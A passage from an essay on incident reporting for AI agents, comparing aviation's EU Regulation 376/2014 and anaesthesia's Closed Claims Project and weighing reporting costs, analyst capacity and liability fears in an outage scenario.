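Supporters of incident reporting usually point to aviation. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest EU Regulation 376/2014 as a model for Article 73. The Regulation requires pilots, controllers and mechanics to report certain events and lets them report others voluntarily. Authorities remove identifying details, and a principle called just culture protects people who report honest mistakes, but not gross negligence or deliberate violations.

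The Regulation is good evidence that a duty to report can coexist with lenient treatment of the person reporting. It is much harder to tell whether it has saved lives. Flying was becoming safer for decades before the Regulation applied in November 2015, and fatal accidents are now too rare for a change to be measurable. Suppose a region had one a year on average and the Regulation halved the rate. There would be about 10 accidents in the ten years before it and 5 in the ten years after. Even if the Regulation had no effect, chance would produce a split at least that favourable about 15 percent of the time. The number of reports cannot be used instead, because it rises when people trust the system more, even if nothing else has changed.

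The other common example, from medicine, is closer to the subject of agents and insurance. In the mid-1980s the American Society of Anesthesiologists began the Closed Claims Project, in which doctors read insurers' files on closed malpractice claims. They found that many of the worst injuries involved breathing problems that better monitoring might have caught. Trout and colleagues credit the project with best practices that "helped drive a sharp reduction in fatalities".

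An often-quoted estimate is that deaths caused by anaesthesia fell from about 100 per million anaesthetics in the early 1980s to about 5. Under the generous assumptions that half the deaths came from breathing problems, that monitors prevented all of them, and that hospitals bought the monitors only because of the project, the project would account for 50 of the 95 deaths avoided per million, or just over half.

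The real share is probably far smaller. The society adopted its first monitoring standards in 1986, before the project had published its best-known findings on breathing. In 2006 Cheney and colleagues, who worked on the project, examined its claims from 1975 to 2000. The proportion that involved death or permanent brain damage fell, but the fall seemed unrelated to the spread of the two main monitors. Drugs, training and equipment also improved in those years. How far the death rate fell is also disputed, since Lagasse estimated in 2002 that it was still about one death in 13,000. It is therefore fair to say that the project helped, but nobody has shown that it was the main cause.

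Reporting might do more for AI agents than it did for anaesthesia, because identical copies of an agent share their faults. Suppose 40 distributors run copies of an agent with the same counting error, and each has a 1 percent chance a month of an outage from it. If each distributor reports nothing and repairs its copy only after its own outage, there will be about 4.5 outages in the first year. If the first distributor to have an outage reports it and the supplier corrects every copy within two weeks, there will be slightly more than one.

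The anaesthetists' method can't simply be copied, because a malpractice claim can take years to close, and by then a supplier would have replaced an agent's model many times. Trout and colleagues similarly expect insurers' loss statistics to lag behind the technology. They recommend a shared incident database for insurers, mandatory disclosure of severe incidents, and a voluntary, anonymised database modelled on the one NASA runs for American aviation. A fast voluntary system seems the most useful of these for an agent's near misses, which don't lead to claims.

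### The case against

Reporting one serious incident costs little compared with the loss. If the Monday notices took 60 hours of staff time at 80 euros an hour, they would cost 4,800 euros, about a quarter of one percent of the loss. Reporting near misses would take far more time. At two rule violations a day and two hours a report, the electricity company would spend 1,460 hours a year, most of one person's job, on events that did no harm. Timing matters more than total hours, because an hour of the engineer's time at 02:30 delays the return of power. The table therefore gives the engineer only one notice, made by a phone call and a short email to the software company. Pustozerova and colleagues list the mandatory content of a report as an open question, partly because the burden of reporting could itself cause further failures.

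Over-reporting also burdens the people who read the reports. If an authority's ten analysts can each study two reports a day, they can handle roughly 4,400 a year. Six distributors reporting every violation would use up that capacity, and the one report about a hospital line would wait in the queue with the minor ones. Broad reporting works only if software groups the minor reports and people read the serious ones, and the analysts would then face the same risk of alert fatigue as control room staff.

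Fear of liability is the most serious objection, because a company with good lawyers can meet every deadline in the table and still disclose almost nothing. According to act legal, the Commission makes clear in its template for the largest AI models that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and under NIS2 notifying doesn't in itself increase a company's liability. But a customer's lawyer can still ask for the trace behind the report. Pustozerova and colleagues mention that concern about exposing intellectual property led to under-reporting under the Biological Weapons Convention.

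The company can reduce this fear among its own staff without waiting for new legislation. If a planner mistyped the false note and says nothing for fear of dismissal, investigators may spend days looking for an intruder, and the authority and the insurer will receive reports about an attack that never took place. If the company has promised in writing not to punish honest mistakes that people report promptly, the planner may ring the control room on Monday morning, and the early warning at 11:00 can already include the likely cause.
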